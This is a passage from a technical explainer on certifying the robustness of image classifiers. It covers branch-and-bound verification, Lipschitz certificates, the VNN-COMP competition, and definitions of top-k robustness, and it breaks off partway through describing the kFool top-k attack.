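With ε = 2.4, the linear bound on the margin over a is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so the proof fails again. The margin over b is at least 0.4, so b is already ruled out. Branch-and-bound continues by picking a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splitting the ball into two parts, one for each case. Within each part the ReLU is exactly linear and needs no enclosing lines.

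If the verifier splits on the sign of u + v, this settles both p and q, and only r and s still need lines. The margin is then at least 1.8 + ¾u + ¼v on both sides of the split.

- Where u + v is positive or zero, this bound is lowest at (−2.4, 2.4), where it equals 0.6. This half of the ball is certified.
- Where u + v is negative, the bound falls as low as −0.6, near the corner (−2.4, −2.4). The verifier splits this half again, on the sign of u − v. No lines remain, the margin is exactly 3 + u on both sides, and it never falls below 0.6.

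All three parts have a positive margin, so the verifier has certified the ball. The first half passed only because the verifier applied the constraint u + v ≥ 0 there. If it had searched the whole square for the lowest value, it would have got −0.6 for that half too.

The same steps succeed for every ε below 3. With ε = 3.2, the verifier eventually reaches a part with no lines left, where the margin falls to −0.2 at a real input, and returns that input as a counterexample.

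### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, because a negative bound neither proves nor disproves the property. Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network is both sound and complete, because repeated splitting eventually leaves only linear pieces.

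A complete check can take a very long time, because if n ReLUs remain undecided, there may be 2ⁿ parts to check. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) timed complete and incomplete checks on a digit classifier with only about 100 neurons. A complete check of one ball took 11 seconds on average, and an incomplete check took less than one second. On a larger convolutional network, several days of computation did not produce exact distances.

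The NP-completeness mentioned in the last section goes back to a 2017 proof by Katz and co-workers about finding a counterexample in a ReLU network. Afzal and colleagues note that this proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. 3-SAT gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A simplified version of the argument turns any such list into a question about local invariance:

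1. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, and let the ball be the l∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½.
2. For each clause, let a ReLU compute 1 minus the sum of its three terms, where "not C" counts as 1 − C. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is zero exactly when the clause is true.
3. For each variable, compute A − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero only when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
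4. Let the margin be the sum of all these numbers.

The margin is positive at the centre, never negative, and zero only at an input that encodes a solution, so proving that it stays positive is the same as proving that the clauses have no solution. A fast and complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. (Strictly, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is the complementary problem.) This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on pictures can be much easier to verify than ones built to encode 3-SAT clauses.

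### Lipschitz certificates

One can avoid examining individual neurons by limiting how fast the margin can change, the idea behind the CLEVER score in the last section. If Lⱼ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin of c over j, and

f_c(x) − fⱼ(x) > εLⱼ  for every rival j,

the label cannot change within distance ε. CLEVER only estimates Lⱼ, but a certificate needs a proven upper bound.

Leino and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer contributes a factor of 1. In the roundabout classifier, the hidden layer stretches every vector by a factor of 2 and the output row for the margin over a has length 1, so the bound is 2. Dividing the margin of 3 by this bound gives a certified l2 radius of 1.5, again half the true distance. The original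 form of the classifier, without the hidden layer, has a constant of 1 and a certified radius of 3.

Leino and colleagues calculate the spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below over repeated steps. If a program stops too early, the constant it computes will be too small, and its certificates may be false.

A constant that holds over the whole input space has to be calculated only once, after which a certificate costs little more than running the network. On ordinarily trained networks the constant is usually so large that it certifies almost nothing. Leino and colleagues therefore built the test into the network and trained the two together. In their GloRo networks (short for "globally robust"), the "no answer" output described earlier is an extra logit, here called "reject". If j is the predicted class and Kᵢ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of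 logit i, the value of the extra output is

max over i ≠ j of  fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

The network computes the strongest rival's logit after the worst conceivable change, in which the rival's score rises as fast as possible while the predicted class's score falls as fast as possible. If the predicted class still has the higher score, the network certifies the label; otherwise it abstains.

In the roundabout classifier, K is 0 for t and 2 for the other two classes. At the origin with ε = 1, the reject output is the larger of −3 + 2 and −4 + 2, which is −1. This is below t's logit of 0, so the network outputs t. With ε = 1.6, the reject output rises to 0.2 and the network abstains, although no change of that size can alter the label. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits.

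During training, "reject" counts as one more class that is never the right answer. The network is therefore penalized for any image it labels correctly but cannot certify, which discourages any steepness that the task doesn't need.

Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier can certify a finite set of points using local Lipschitz constants, calculated separately around each image, then another classifier can give the same answers on those points and certify all of them with one global constant. Using a global constant therefore need not reduce the number of points certified. The proof constructs a function that rises at the same rate everywhere with distance from the boundary. It doesn't show that training will find such a function, or that multiplying spectral norms would give a tight enough bound on its constant.

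### Between the proof and the attack

A verifier checks one radius at a time. To find the largest radius it can certify, Liu and colleagues use a binary search, trying a larger ball after each success and a smaller one after each failure. The result is a lower bound on D(x), the length of the smallest label-changing perturbation, while the length of any successful attack is an upper bound. For the roundabout classifier in the l∞ norm, linear bounds certify distances up to 2. If an attack succeeds at u = −3.06, D(x) lies between 2 and 3.06.

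Nobody knows whether the label can change inside that gap. A wide gap also doesn't show whether the verifier was too loose or the attack too weak. In this example, nearly all of the gap comes from the verifier, since branch-and-bound raises the lower bound to 3.

Liu and colleagues compared incomplete verification with exact distances on their small digit classifier. Excluding cases where incomplete verification certified nothing, its radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. For larger networks, the evidence is only indirect. Xiao and colleagues used better linear bounds for max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and certified radii up to 110.6% larger than those of an earlier verifier. Both verifiers were tested on the same networks, so the earlier one's smaller radii reflected the weakness of its proofs.

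Over a whole test set, robust accuracy lies between the two bounds. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) report both for changes to a few pixels in *FOCUSBRANCH*. On one network, they took 100 correctly classified digits and allowed five pixels to change. An attack found a label change within that limit for 43 digits, and their verifier certified 52. Neither method settled the other five, so robust accuracy on this sample was between 52% and 57%. With six pixels, the range widened to between 29% and 46%.

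### The verification competition

Verifiers have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

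α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it has every year since 2021. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs them on graphics processors. The α refers to optimising the slopes of the lower lines, and the β to using the conditions from earlier splits when calculating a bound. These choices decided the outcome in the small example above. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses the mixed-integer method from the last section.

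The penalty for wrong answers encourages caution, but the competition can't fully test soundness because the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample. The competition also ranks verifiers on given networks, so it doesn't measure how accurate a network can be while remaining certifiable. For networks too large for these methods, researchers often use certificates based on random noise, which hold only with high probability. A later section covers these certificates.

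### Many balls at once

Researchers usually want results for a whole test set, but most verifiers start over with each image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, save time by verifying several balls together. Merging the balls at the input would not work, because even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in the l∞ norm, far more than a usual ε, and any region containing both balls would include many inputs that belong to neither.

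The verifier BaVerLy analyses each ball separately up to a middle layer, where the network has discarded much of what distinguishes the images. It then merges balls whose images belong to the same class and activate similar sets of neurons. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is certified. If it fails, the solver identifies one ball that may have caused the failure, and BaVerLy checks that ball alone and continues with the rest. The method remains complete, and it learns how large to make the groups as it runs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.3 times faster on average than checking the balls one by one. In the best case, it cut the time from 24 hours to 6.

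### Changes to a few pixels

Verification needs different methods when the limit is on the number of changed pixels, because an l0 ball is a union of many thin pieces, one for each set of pixels that may change. A 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Within each set the pixels may take any permitted value, so the smallest box containing all the pieces is the entire input space. A verifier that starts from this box will usually fail, since a useful network does not give every possible image the same label.

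Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, show how to evaluate a linear bound exactly when at most k pixels may change. The verifier calculates how far each pixel alone could lower the function, then adds up only the k largest effects. In one of their examples, the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 at the original input, and the three pixels could lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The minimum is −12 if all three may change, but −10.6 if only two may. In their small network, this and similar improvements raise the lower bound on the final output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

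They added this calculation to CoVerD, a complete verifier that covers the possible changes with larger sets of pixels. For example, four pixels have six pairs, but three well-chosen sets of three contain every pair, so three proofs can replace six. The new version, top-t-CoVerD, was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster than CoVerD on the most difficult cases. The t in its name is the number of pixels that may change and is unrelated to top-k predictions.

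FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, can also start from the whole ball and specify the changed pixels one at a time. If the verifier cannot certify all changes to five pixels at once, it checks the case where pixel 1 changes along with any four others, then the case for pixel 2, and so on. Each case has a tighter bound than the whole ball, and the verifier subdivides only the cases it still cannot certify. FocusBranch can also use covering sets like CoVerD's, and it tests a sample of cases to choose the plan that looks fastest.

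The table shows how many cases each verifier certified with five changed pixels and a half-hour limit per case. Deng and colleagues had first removed images with a known counterexample.

| Verifier | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks | Total of 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| top-t-CoVerD | 179 | 196 | 375 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |

Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from engineering, because it processes many cases together on the graphics processor and top-t-CoVerD cannot. The time limit was also much shorter than the five hours per image in CoVerD's own evaluation. All of these networks are small. On the only CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, Deng and colleagues tested just ten images with three changed pixels and certified four of the five candidates.

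### The influence of the training seed

Training with a different random seed gives a slightly different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified at an l∞ radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. For networks that classified images of the Martian surface by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

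The contrast with accuracy arises partly because training stopped once a network reached a fixed accuracy. The average certified share on MNIST also fell steeply with the radius, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points could therefore come from networks whose certified distances typically differ by only about a seventh, which is another reason to plot results over a range of radii.

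Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement in each was between 2 and 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval. The ten MNIST networks were trained without a robustness objective, so the spread for the methods in those papers may be smaller. But without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether a gain of a few points came from the method or the seed.

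Choosing the best of several seeds is not reliable. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and compared how the networks did on each. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of 0.97 or more. On the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers only one input, so certifying a test set guarantees nothing about a new photograph. A system that needs a guarantee for each new photograph must run the verifier on it. Liu and colleagues tried this, using the certified radius as a sign of whether to trust the classifier's answer. On one MNIST network, rejecting every input with a certified l∞ radius below 0.01 removed 75% of the misclassified images and only 3% of the correctly classified ones. It also removed all of the adversarial examples from two attacks that look for the smallest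 change that alters the label, which leaves the examples close to a decision boundary. An attacker who knew the rule could push examples further past the boundary to avoid rejection. On a CIFAR-10 network, examples from a cruder attack that takes one large step had almost the same radii as ordinary images.

A certificate also covers only one norm and one radius. It extends to another norm only for balls that lie inside the certified one. An l∞ certificate of radius ε also holds for the l2 ball of that radius, but an l2 certificate of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps. Neither certificate guarantees much about a slight rotation, which can change many pixels by large amounts.

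Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, while computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different logits from the same weights, and a margin that is just above zero in exact arithmetic can be negative on the machine that runs the network.

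Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Le and Cao cite work by Jia and Rinard, who built networks in 2021 that exploit such weaknesses. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and co-workers on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state in the 2025 competition report that their bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic.

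The competition had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by up to a small fixed tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its condition exactly, and the organisers recalculated the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output met its condition only within 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so for inputs extremely close to a boundary the verdict can still depend on the machine's arithmetic.

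## What a stable top-k prediction can mean

All the proofs in the last section guarantee that the label in first place doesn't change. Many systems show the user several labels, such as a shopping app that suggests products matching a photograph, and these systems may not need a fixed first place. A stable list can mean that one particular label stays on it, that all its labels stay, or that they also keep their order. In the small classifier, one of these conditions fails at a distance of 0.71 and another holds up to a distance of 5.

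Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest logits at x, ignoring ties for now. At the origin, the small classifier ranks the classes t, a, b, so F¹ is {t}, F² is {t, a} and F³ is {t, a, b}. All distances in this section use the l2 norm.

### One label stays on the list

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, carried top-k accuracy over to altered images in the most direct way. They ask that the correct label y still be among the k highest after any small change:

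y ∈ Fᵏ(x′)  for every x′ within ε of x.

This is top-k membership. Their classifier ranks labels by how often each one wins under random noise, but the definition works for any ranking. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) still use it in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, where an attacker can repaint one region of the image at will. The set of repainted images replaces the ball, and the condition on the correct label is the same.

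Staying in the top k gets easier as k grows, because a label among the two highest is also among the three highest. In the small classifier, t keeps first place up to a distance of 3. To push t out of the top 2, a single change must put both a and b above it, and the nearest point where this can happen is 5 away, as the next section shows. Nothing can push t out of the top 3, because there are only three classes. Since a certificate for one k also covers every larger k, Zhou and colleagues can describe each image by the smallest k for which a method certifies its correct label. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a value of 1,000 means that the method guarantees nothing.

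Membership doesn't restrict which other labels appear or which one comes first. At (0, −4.5), the small classifier ranks b first, t second and a third, although b was last at the origin. One danger that Zhou and colleagues describe is that a patch could move a counterfeit product or a toxic herb to the top of an app's list. A membership certificate with k above 1 doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the correct label is still among the top k.

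### The list keeps its members

Top-k set invariance requires the same k labels throughout the ball:

Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x)  for every x′ within ε of x.

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson arrive at this condition by asking why people use top-k accuracy. If a picture shows two kinds of object, either label could be the correct one, so they argue that a guarantee should protect every label on the list equally.

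The top-k set is invariant exactly when all k original labels stay in the top k, because they then fill every place. The radius for the set is therefore the smallest of the k membership radii. At the origin with k = 2, t stays in the top 2 up to a distance of 5, but a drops out as soon as b overtakes it. The margin of a over b is 1 − u + v, which equals 1 at the origin and has a gradient of length √2, so the top-2 set is invariant only up to a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

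For any ε between 0.71 and 3, the small classifier is top-1 invariant at the origin but not top-2 invariant, so moving from top-1 to top-2 does not relax the requirement here. Accuracy is different, because an answer that is right under top-1 accuracy is always right under top-2 accuracy. *Relaxing Local Robustness* illustrates the same failure of invariance with four logits, which can change enough for the third class to catch up with the second but not enough for the second to catch up with the first.

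The top-2 set can also stay the same when the top prediction changes, so neither kind of stability implies the other. At (−2.5, 0), one of the test points from the first section, the logits are 0 for t, −0.5 for a and −4 for b. The prediction changes at a distance of 0.5, but the top-2 set {t, a} stays the same until b's logit exceeds a's, at a distance of 3.5/√2, or about 2.47.

Whether the top-k set stays the same depends on the gap between the scores of the labels ranked k and k + 1. Increasing k can make this gap wider or narrower. On ImageNet with k = 5, the labels ranked fifth and sixth may both be unrelated to the picture. A classifier could recognise a goldfish by a large margin and still fail top-5 set invariance because those two labels swapped places.

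### The list keeps its order

A stricter criterion also requires the first k labels to stay in the same order. If there are no ties, this means that each of the sets F¹, …, Fᵏ must be invariant, because the label in place j is the one in Fʲ but not in Fʲ⁻¹. The radius is the smallest of these sets' radii, so it cannot increase with k. At the origin it is 3 for k = 1 and 0.71 for k = 2. At (−2.5, 0) it is 0.5 for both values of k, because a much smaller input change is needed to swap t and a than to push either out of the top 2.

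People who design attacks have given order more attention. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) describes attacks that force k chosen wrong labels into the first k places in a chosen order. *QuadAttack* (2023) argues that controlling the order makes an attack harder to notice, because the false list can still look plausible in its context. In one of its examples, an attacker wants to delay a patient's treatment by changing the risk level that a classifier assigns, but an implausible result might alert the staff.

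An ordered attack must produce one particular list of labels, which is much harder than breaking the invariant order, because swapping any two neighbouring labels breaks it. The list may therefore still be very unstable even if an ordered attack fails. Jia and colleagues named certificates for top-k ranking as future work.

### Relaxed top-K robustness

Since set invariance can be harder to satisfy than ordinary invariance, Leino and Fredrikson let the size of the set vary. Their relaxed top-K robustness, or RTK, requires the top-k set to be invariant for at least one k from 1 to K. When K = 1, RTK is ordinary local invariance. Raising K can make RTK easier to satisfy but never harder, because it adds sets that could meet the requirement. The RTK radius is the largest of the set radii for k = 1 to K.

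At (−2.5, 0), the prediction alone is invariant up to a radius of 0.5, while RT2 (RTK with K = 2) holds up to 2.47, because t and a may change places as long as b stays below both. At the origin, the RT2 radius is still 3, the same as for the prediction alone, because the top-2 set has a smaller radius. RTK therefore helps most with images whose most likely labels have similar scores, well above the rest, such as a photo of a leopard that the classifier could easily take for a jaguar.

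In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, the classifier can output an invariant set. At (−2.5, 0) with ε = 1, the output would be "t or a", and no input change within that distance could alter it. If none of the K sets is invariant, the classifier abstains.

### One k for the whole ball, or one for each point

The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 prints the definition of RTK as follows, with its symbols partly written out:

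for every x′:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  implies  there is a k ≤ K with Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x′).

The formula puts "there is a k" after "for every x′", so it allows a different k for each altered input, unlike the property described above. In the sentence introducing the formula, a point is RTK robust "if it is top-k robust for some k in {1,...,K}", which means one k for the whole ball. Leino and Fredrikson also begin their proof in the *Supplementary Material* by stating that they must find a single k that works for every x′. Their certificate does this by checking, for one k at a time, that every label in Fᵏ(x) stays ahead of every label outside it.

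The two readings, which one can call pointwise and fixed-k, give different radii. Take the origin with K = 2 and ε = 3.5:

- Where u is below −3, a is first and t is second, so F² is still {t, a}.
- Everywhere else in the ball, t is first, so F¹ is still {t}.

At every point in the ball, F¹ or F² is the same as at the origin, so the pointwise condition holds. But F¹ has changed at (−3.2, 0) and F² has changed at (1, −1), where b is ahead of a, so no single k works for the whole ball and the fixed-k condition fails. The fixed-k condition holds only up to radius 3, and the pointwise condition holds up to radius 4, where b overtakes t. Just beyond (0, −4), the order is b, t, a, and both F¹ and F² differ from those at the origin.

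This discrepancy doesn't affect the certificates, because a single k that works for the whole ball also satisfies the printed formula. It does matter to someone writing an attack from the formula, who must find a single point at which all K sets have changed to refute the pointwise condition, even though changing each set at a different point is enough to refute the fixed-k condition.

Only the fixed-k reading gives a set that the classifier could output throughout the ball, so it is evidently the one that Leino and Fredrikson intended. The pointwise reading is still useful, because it guarantees that an attacker can change the prediction only to one of the original top K labels and cannot remove the original prediction from the top K. Suppose that Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for some k up to K. The label that was first at x is in Fᵏ(x), so it is also in Fᵏ(x′) and therefore in the top K at x′. The same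 argument with x and x′ swapped shows that the label that is first at x′ was already in the top K at x.

With K = 2, these two guarantees together are equivalent to the pointwise condition. If t is still first, F¹ is unchanged. If t has lost first place to a, it must now be second because it is still in the top 2, and a was already in the top 2, so F² is unchanged. For larger K, both guarantees can hold while the pointwise condition fails. If the original order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the new one is 2, 4, 1, 3, then with K = 3 the old prediction is still in the top 3 and the new one was there before, but F¹, F² and F³ have all changed.

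Keeping the original prediction in the top K is not enough by itself to satisfy the pointwise or fixed-k condition, even when K = 2. At (0, −4.5), t is second and so still in the top 2, but both conditions fail because b, originally last, is now first.

The table gives the radius of each demand for the small classifier, with k and K equal to 2.

| Demand | At (0, 0) | At (−2.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
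| Same top 2 in the same order | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Same top-2 set | 0.71 | 2.47 |
| Same prediction | 3 | 0.5 |
| RT2, fixed k | 3 | 2.47 |
| RT2, pointwise | 4 | 4 |
| Original prediction t stays in the top 2 | 5 | 4.03 |

An unchanged order implies both an unchanged set and an unchanged prediction. Either of those implies fixed-k RT2, which implies pointwise RT2, which implies that t stays in the top 2. None of these implications holds in reverse, and for each one the two radii differ in at least one column. The same chain holds for any K, with the set and the order taken over the first K labels.

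The last implication applies only to the label originally ranked first. At the origin, fixed-k RT2 holds up to ε = 3, but the second-ranked label, a, can leave the top 2 at ε = 0.71. If a is the correct label, an RT2 certificate at ε = 1 does not guarantee that it stays in the top 2.

### Ties

*Relaxing Local Robustness* defines Fᵏ(x) as all classes whose logit is at least as high as the k-th highest, so a tie can make the set larger than k. At (−3, −4), all three logits are 0, so F² contains all three classes, and t still counts as a member of the top 2 at a distance of exactly 5. The top-2 set has already changed at exactly 1/√2, because the tie between a and b adds b to it. Including tied labels therefore makes membership slightly easier and set invariance slightly harder, but only at exactly these distances, and the radii stay the same.

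Jia and colleagues break ties at random and guarantee top-k membership only for changes strictly smaller than the certified radius. Zhou and colleagues rank labels by votes from partly hidden copies of the image. Ties can easily happen because votes are whole numbers, so Zhou and colleagues cautiously count a rival that could tie with the correct label as ranked above it.

The proof by Leino and Fredrikson assumes, supposedly without loss of generality, that all logits are different. If their definition is taken literally, this assumption does exclude some cases. At (−3, 0), the labels t and a are tied for first place, so F¹ is {t, a}. Both lead b by 4, and a change of length 1 can reduce either lead by at most √2, so the certificate for K = 1 and ε = 1 would succeed. But F¹ is {t} just to the right of this point and {a} just to the left, so it is not invariant at any radius. Exact ties are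 rare, and a program that always keeps exactly k labels would reject the point, because the tied label it leaves out has a margin of zero.

### Which label to certify when the correct one is unknown

Jia and colleagues count a test image as certified at ε if the membership radius of its correct label is at least ε. Leino and Fredrikson object that nobody knows the correct label of a new image, so a deployed system could not issue such a certificate. They require certification not to depend on the correct label. They also reject using the predicted label instead, because a top-k list is meant to allow for cases where any of its labels may be right.

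*Relaxing Local Robustness* considers a simple repair, computing the membership radius of every label on the list and using the smallest. As shown above, this certifies set invariance, which does not relax ordinary invariance. The paper concludes that RTK is the right counterpart to top-k accuracy and presents it as the first top-k notion of robustness certifiable without the true label.

The objection matters little when membership is measured on a test set, where the labels are known. Top-k accuracy, VRA and the measure that Leino and Fredrikson use for their own property all depend on the true label. For each test image, they take the largest k up to K for which they can certify the top-k set, and count the image as a success if that set contains the true label. They call the share of successes RTK VRA. The table shows the measures for the four test points from the first section, with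 ε = 1 and K = 2.

| Input | True label | Correct and invariant | Largest invariant set, k ≤ 2 | Set contains true label | True label stays in the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | t | yes | {t} | yes | yes |
| (−2.5, 0) | t | no | {t, a} | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | a | no | {t} | no | no |
| (−5, 0) | a | yes | {a, t} | yes | yes |

VRA is still 50%. RT2 VRA is 75%, and so is certified top-2 accuracy, which counts the points whose true label is sure to stay in the top two. Top-2 accuracy without any perturbation is 100%. It is higher because of the point (1, 1), where the true label is in second place and b can overtake it at a distance of 0.71. At ε = 3.5, VRA falls to 0% and RT2 VRA to 25%, but certified top-2 accuracy stays at 75%.

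For the same classifier and exact radii, RTK VRA cannot exceed certified top-K accuracy, because a true label that belongs to an invariant set of at most K labels stays in the top K. Reported values from different papers may not follow this order, since the classifiers differ and the proofs may be looser for one property than for the other.

Membership is also useful in deployment, because the label need not be the correct one. The theorem of Jia and colleagues holds for any label, and their procedure takes the label as an input. A system could give a separate radius for each label on its list. At the origin, it could report that label t stays in the top 2 up to a distance of 5 and label a up to 0.71. If t is correct, the user has a far stronger guarantee than the smaller radius alone would suggest. Someone who cares about a particular label, such as a warning that must not disappear from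 the list, can certify it without knowing whether it is correct.

Certifying one label is not enough, though, if the received image may already have been attacked. A certificate for the received image also covers the original if the original lies within ε of it. Suppose the original image is at the origin, with a as its correct label, and an attacker moves it by 0.8 to about (0.57, −0.57). At the new point b ranks above a, so the list changes from t, a to t, b. The membership radius of t there is about 4.95, which correctly implies that t was on the original list, but this certificate does not show that a has dropped off.

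The radius for b is only about 0.09, which would be a warning to the user. The user can be sure that the received list has the same members as the original only if every label's radius is at least as large as the attack, which is again set invariance. An RT2 classifier with ε = 0.8 would output {t} for both the original and the received image. It would omit the correct label a in both cases, but it would not include b in a certified answer.

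## The smallest perturbation that pushes the correct label out of the top k

A label leaves the top k when at least k other labels score higher at the same altered input. If k labels each score higher somewhere in the ball, the original label may still stay in the top k, because they may do so at different points. In the small classifier, a scores higher than t where u is below −3, and b scores higher than t where v is below −4, so t drops to third only where both conditions hold. The nearest point of that region to the origin is its corner, (−3, −4), at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is the radius in the last section's table.

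Let Dᵏ(x) be the length of the shortest perturbation that pushes the correct label y out of the top k. For k = 1, it is the distance D(x) used so far. With more classes, any group of k rivals can cause the failure, so the inputs that fail form a union of intersections:

⋃ over groups S of k rivals  ⋂ over j in S  {x′ : fⱼ(x′) > f_y(x′)}.

ImageNet has 999 labels other than y, which form about 8.2 trillion groups of five. A program can check a single input without going through these groups, by sorting the other labels' scores and seeing whether the k-th highest exceeds the score of y. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds its attack on this test.

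Finding the nearest input that fails is harder, because the k rivals with the nearest boundaries may not be the ones that the shortest perturbation raises above the correct label. Suppose the small classifier had a fourth class d with the logit −3.5 + u. The distances to the boundaries would be 3 for a, 3.5 for d and 4 for b. But a scores above t only on the far left and d only on the far right, so no input puts both above t. The shortest perturbation still raises a and b above t, and has length 5.

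### A lower bound from single rivals

Let Dⱼ be the length of the shortest perturbation that puts rival j above y, ignoring all other classes. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and call the k-th one D₍ₖ₎. Then

Dᵏ(x) ≥ D₍ₖ₎.

To prove this, suppose a perturbation δ pushes y out of the top k. Then at least k rivals are above y at x + δ, and ‖δ‖ is at least Dⱼ for each of them. Only k − 1 rivals come before the k-th in the sorted list, so at least one of the rivals above y has a distance of at least D₍ₖ₎. Therefore ‖δ‖ is at least D₍ₖ₎.

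The proof works for any network and any norm. For the small classifier at the origin with k = 2, it gives a lower bound of 4, while the true l2 distance is 5. At (−2.5, 0), where the distances to the individual boundaries are 0.5 and 4, the bound is again 4 and the true distance is 4.03. In the l∞ norm, the bound is exact at the origin because changing both input numbers by 4 reaches both boundaries.

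The bound is guaranteed to hold only if it is computed from the true single-rival distances or from proven lower bounds on them. The perturbation lengths that attacks find are upper bounds on those distances, so using them in the formula guarantees nothing.

### The angle between the directions

How far the true distance exceeds the bound depends on where the boundaries lie. If b's logit were −4 − u, b would overtake t at u = −4, in the same direction as a. The shortest move to b's boundary would cross a's boundary on the way, so the joint distance would be 4, equal to the bound. If b's logit were −4 + u instead, b would overtake t only when u > 4, and a only when u < −3. No perturbation could then push t out of the top 2, although the single distances would still be 3 and 4.

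Between these extremes, let θ be the angle between the shortest paths to the two boundaries. If cos θ is at least 3/4, the path to b's boundary also crosses a's, and the joint distance is 4. For larger angles short of 180°, the nearest failing point lies where the boundaries meet, at a distance of

√(3² + 4² − 2 · 3 · 4 · cos θ) / sin θ.

| Angle between the two paths | Distance at which t leaves the top 2 |
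|---|---|
| 0° to 41° | 4 |
| 60° | 4.16 |
| 90° | 5 |
| 120° | 7.02 |
| 150° | 13.5 |
| 180° | never |

In an image classifier, lowering the logit of the correct label t moves the input closer to the boundary with every rival label, so the shortest paths to these boundaries often partly align. If all logits had gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, the paths to any two boundaries would form an angle of 60°. If k boundaries were also equally far away, the distance needed to reach all of them at once would be √(2k/(k + 1)) times the distance to one. This factor is 1.29 for k = 5 and stays below √2 (about 1.41) for any k. The small classifier lacks this alignment because its logit for t is constant. Real gradients are less regular, so these factors are only a rough guide.

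### kFool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, extended DeepFool to the top k. DeepFool moves to the nearest boundary, which may take the image away from the others. Their attack, kFool, looks for a direction that approaches k boundaries at once:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients, and treat the network as linear.
2. Take the k rivals with the highest logits. For each, compute the distance to its boundary and an arrow of length 1 pointing straight at it.
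3. Add up the arrows to get a vector s, and add up the distances to get a number d.
4. Move a distance of d/‖s‖ in the direction of s.
5. Stop if the label has left the top k. Otherwise, repeat.

At the origin of the small classifier with k = 2, the arrows are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so s is (−1, −1), with length √2, and d is 3 + 4 = 7. The first step goes to (−3.5, −3.5). Its length is 7/√2 ≈ 4.95, which is too short because it is less than 5. The logits there are 0 for t, 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, so only a has overtaken t.

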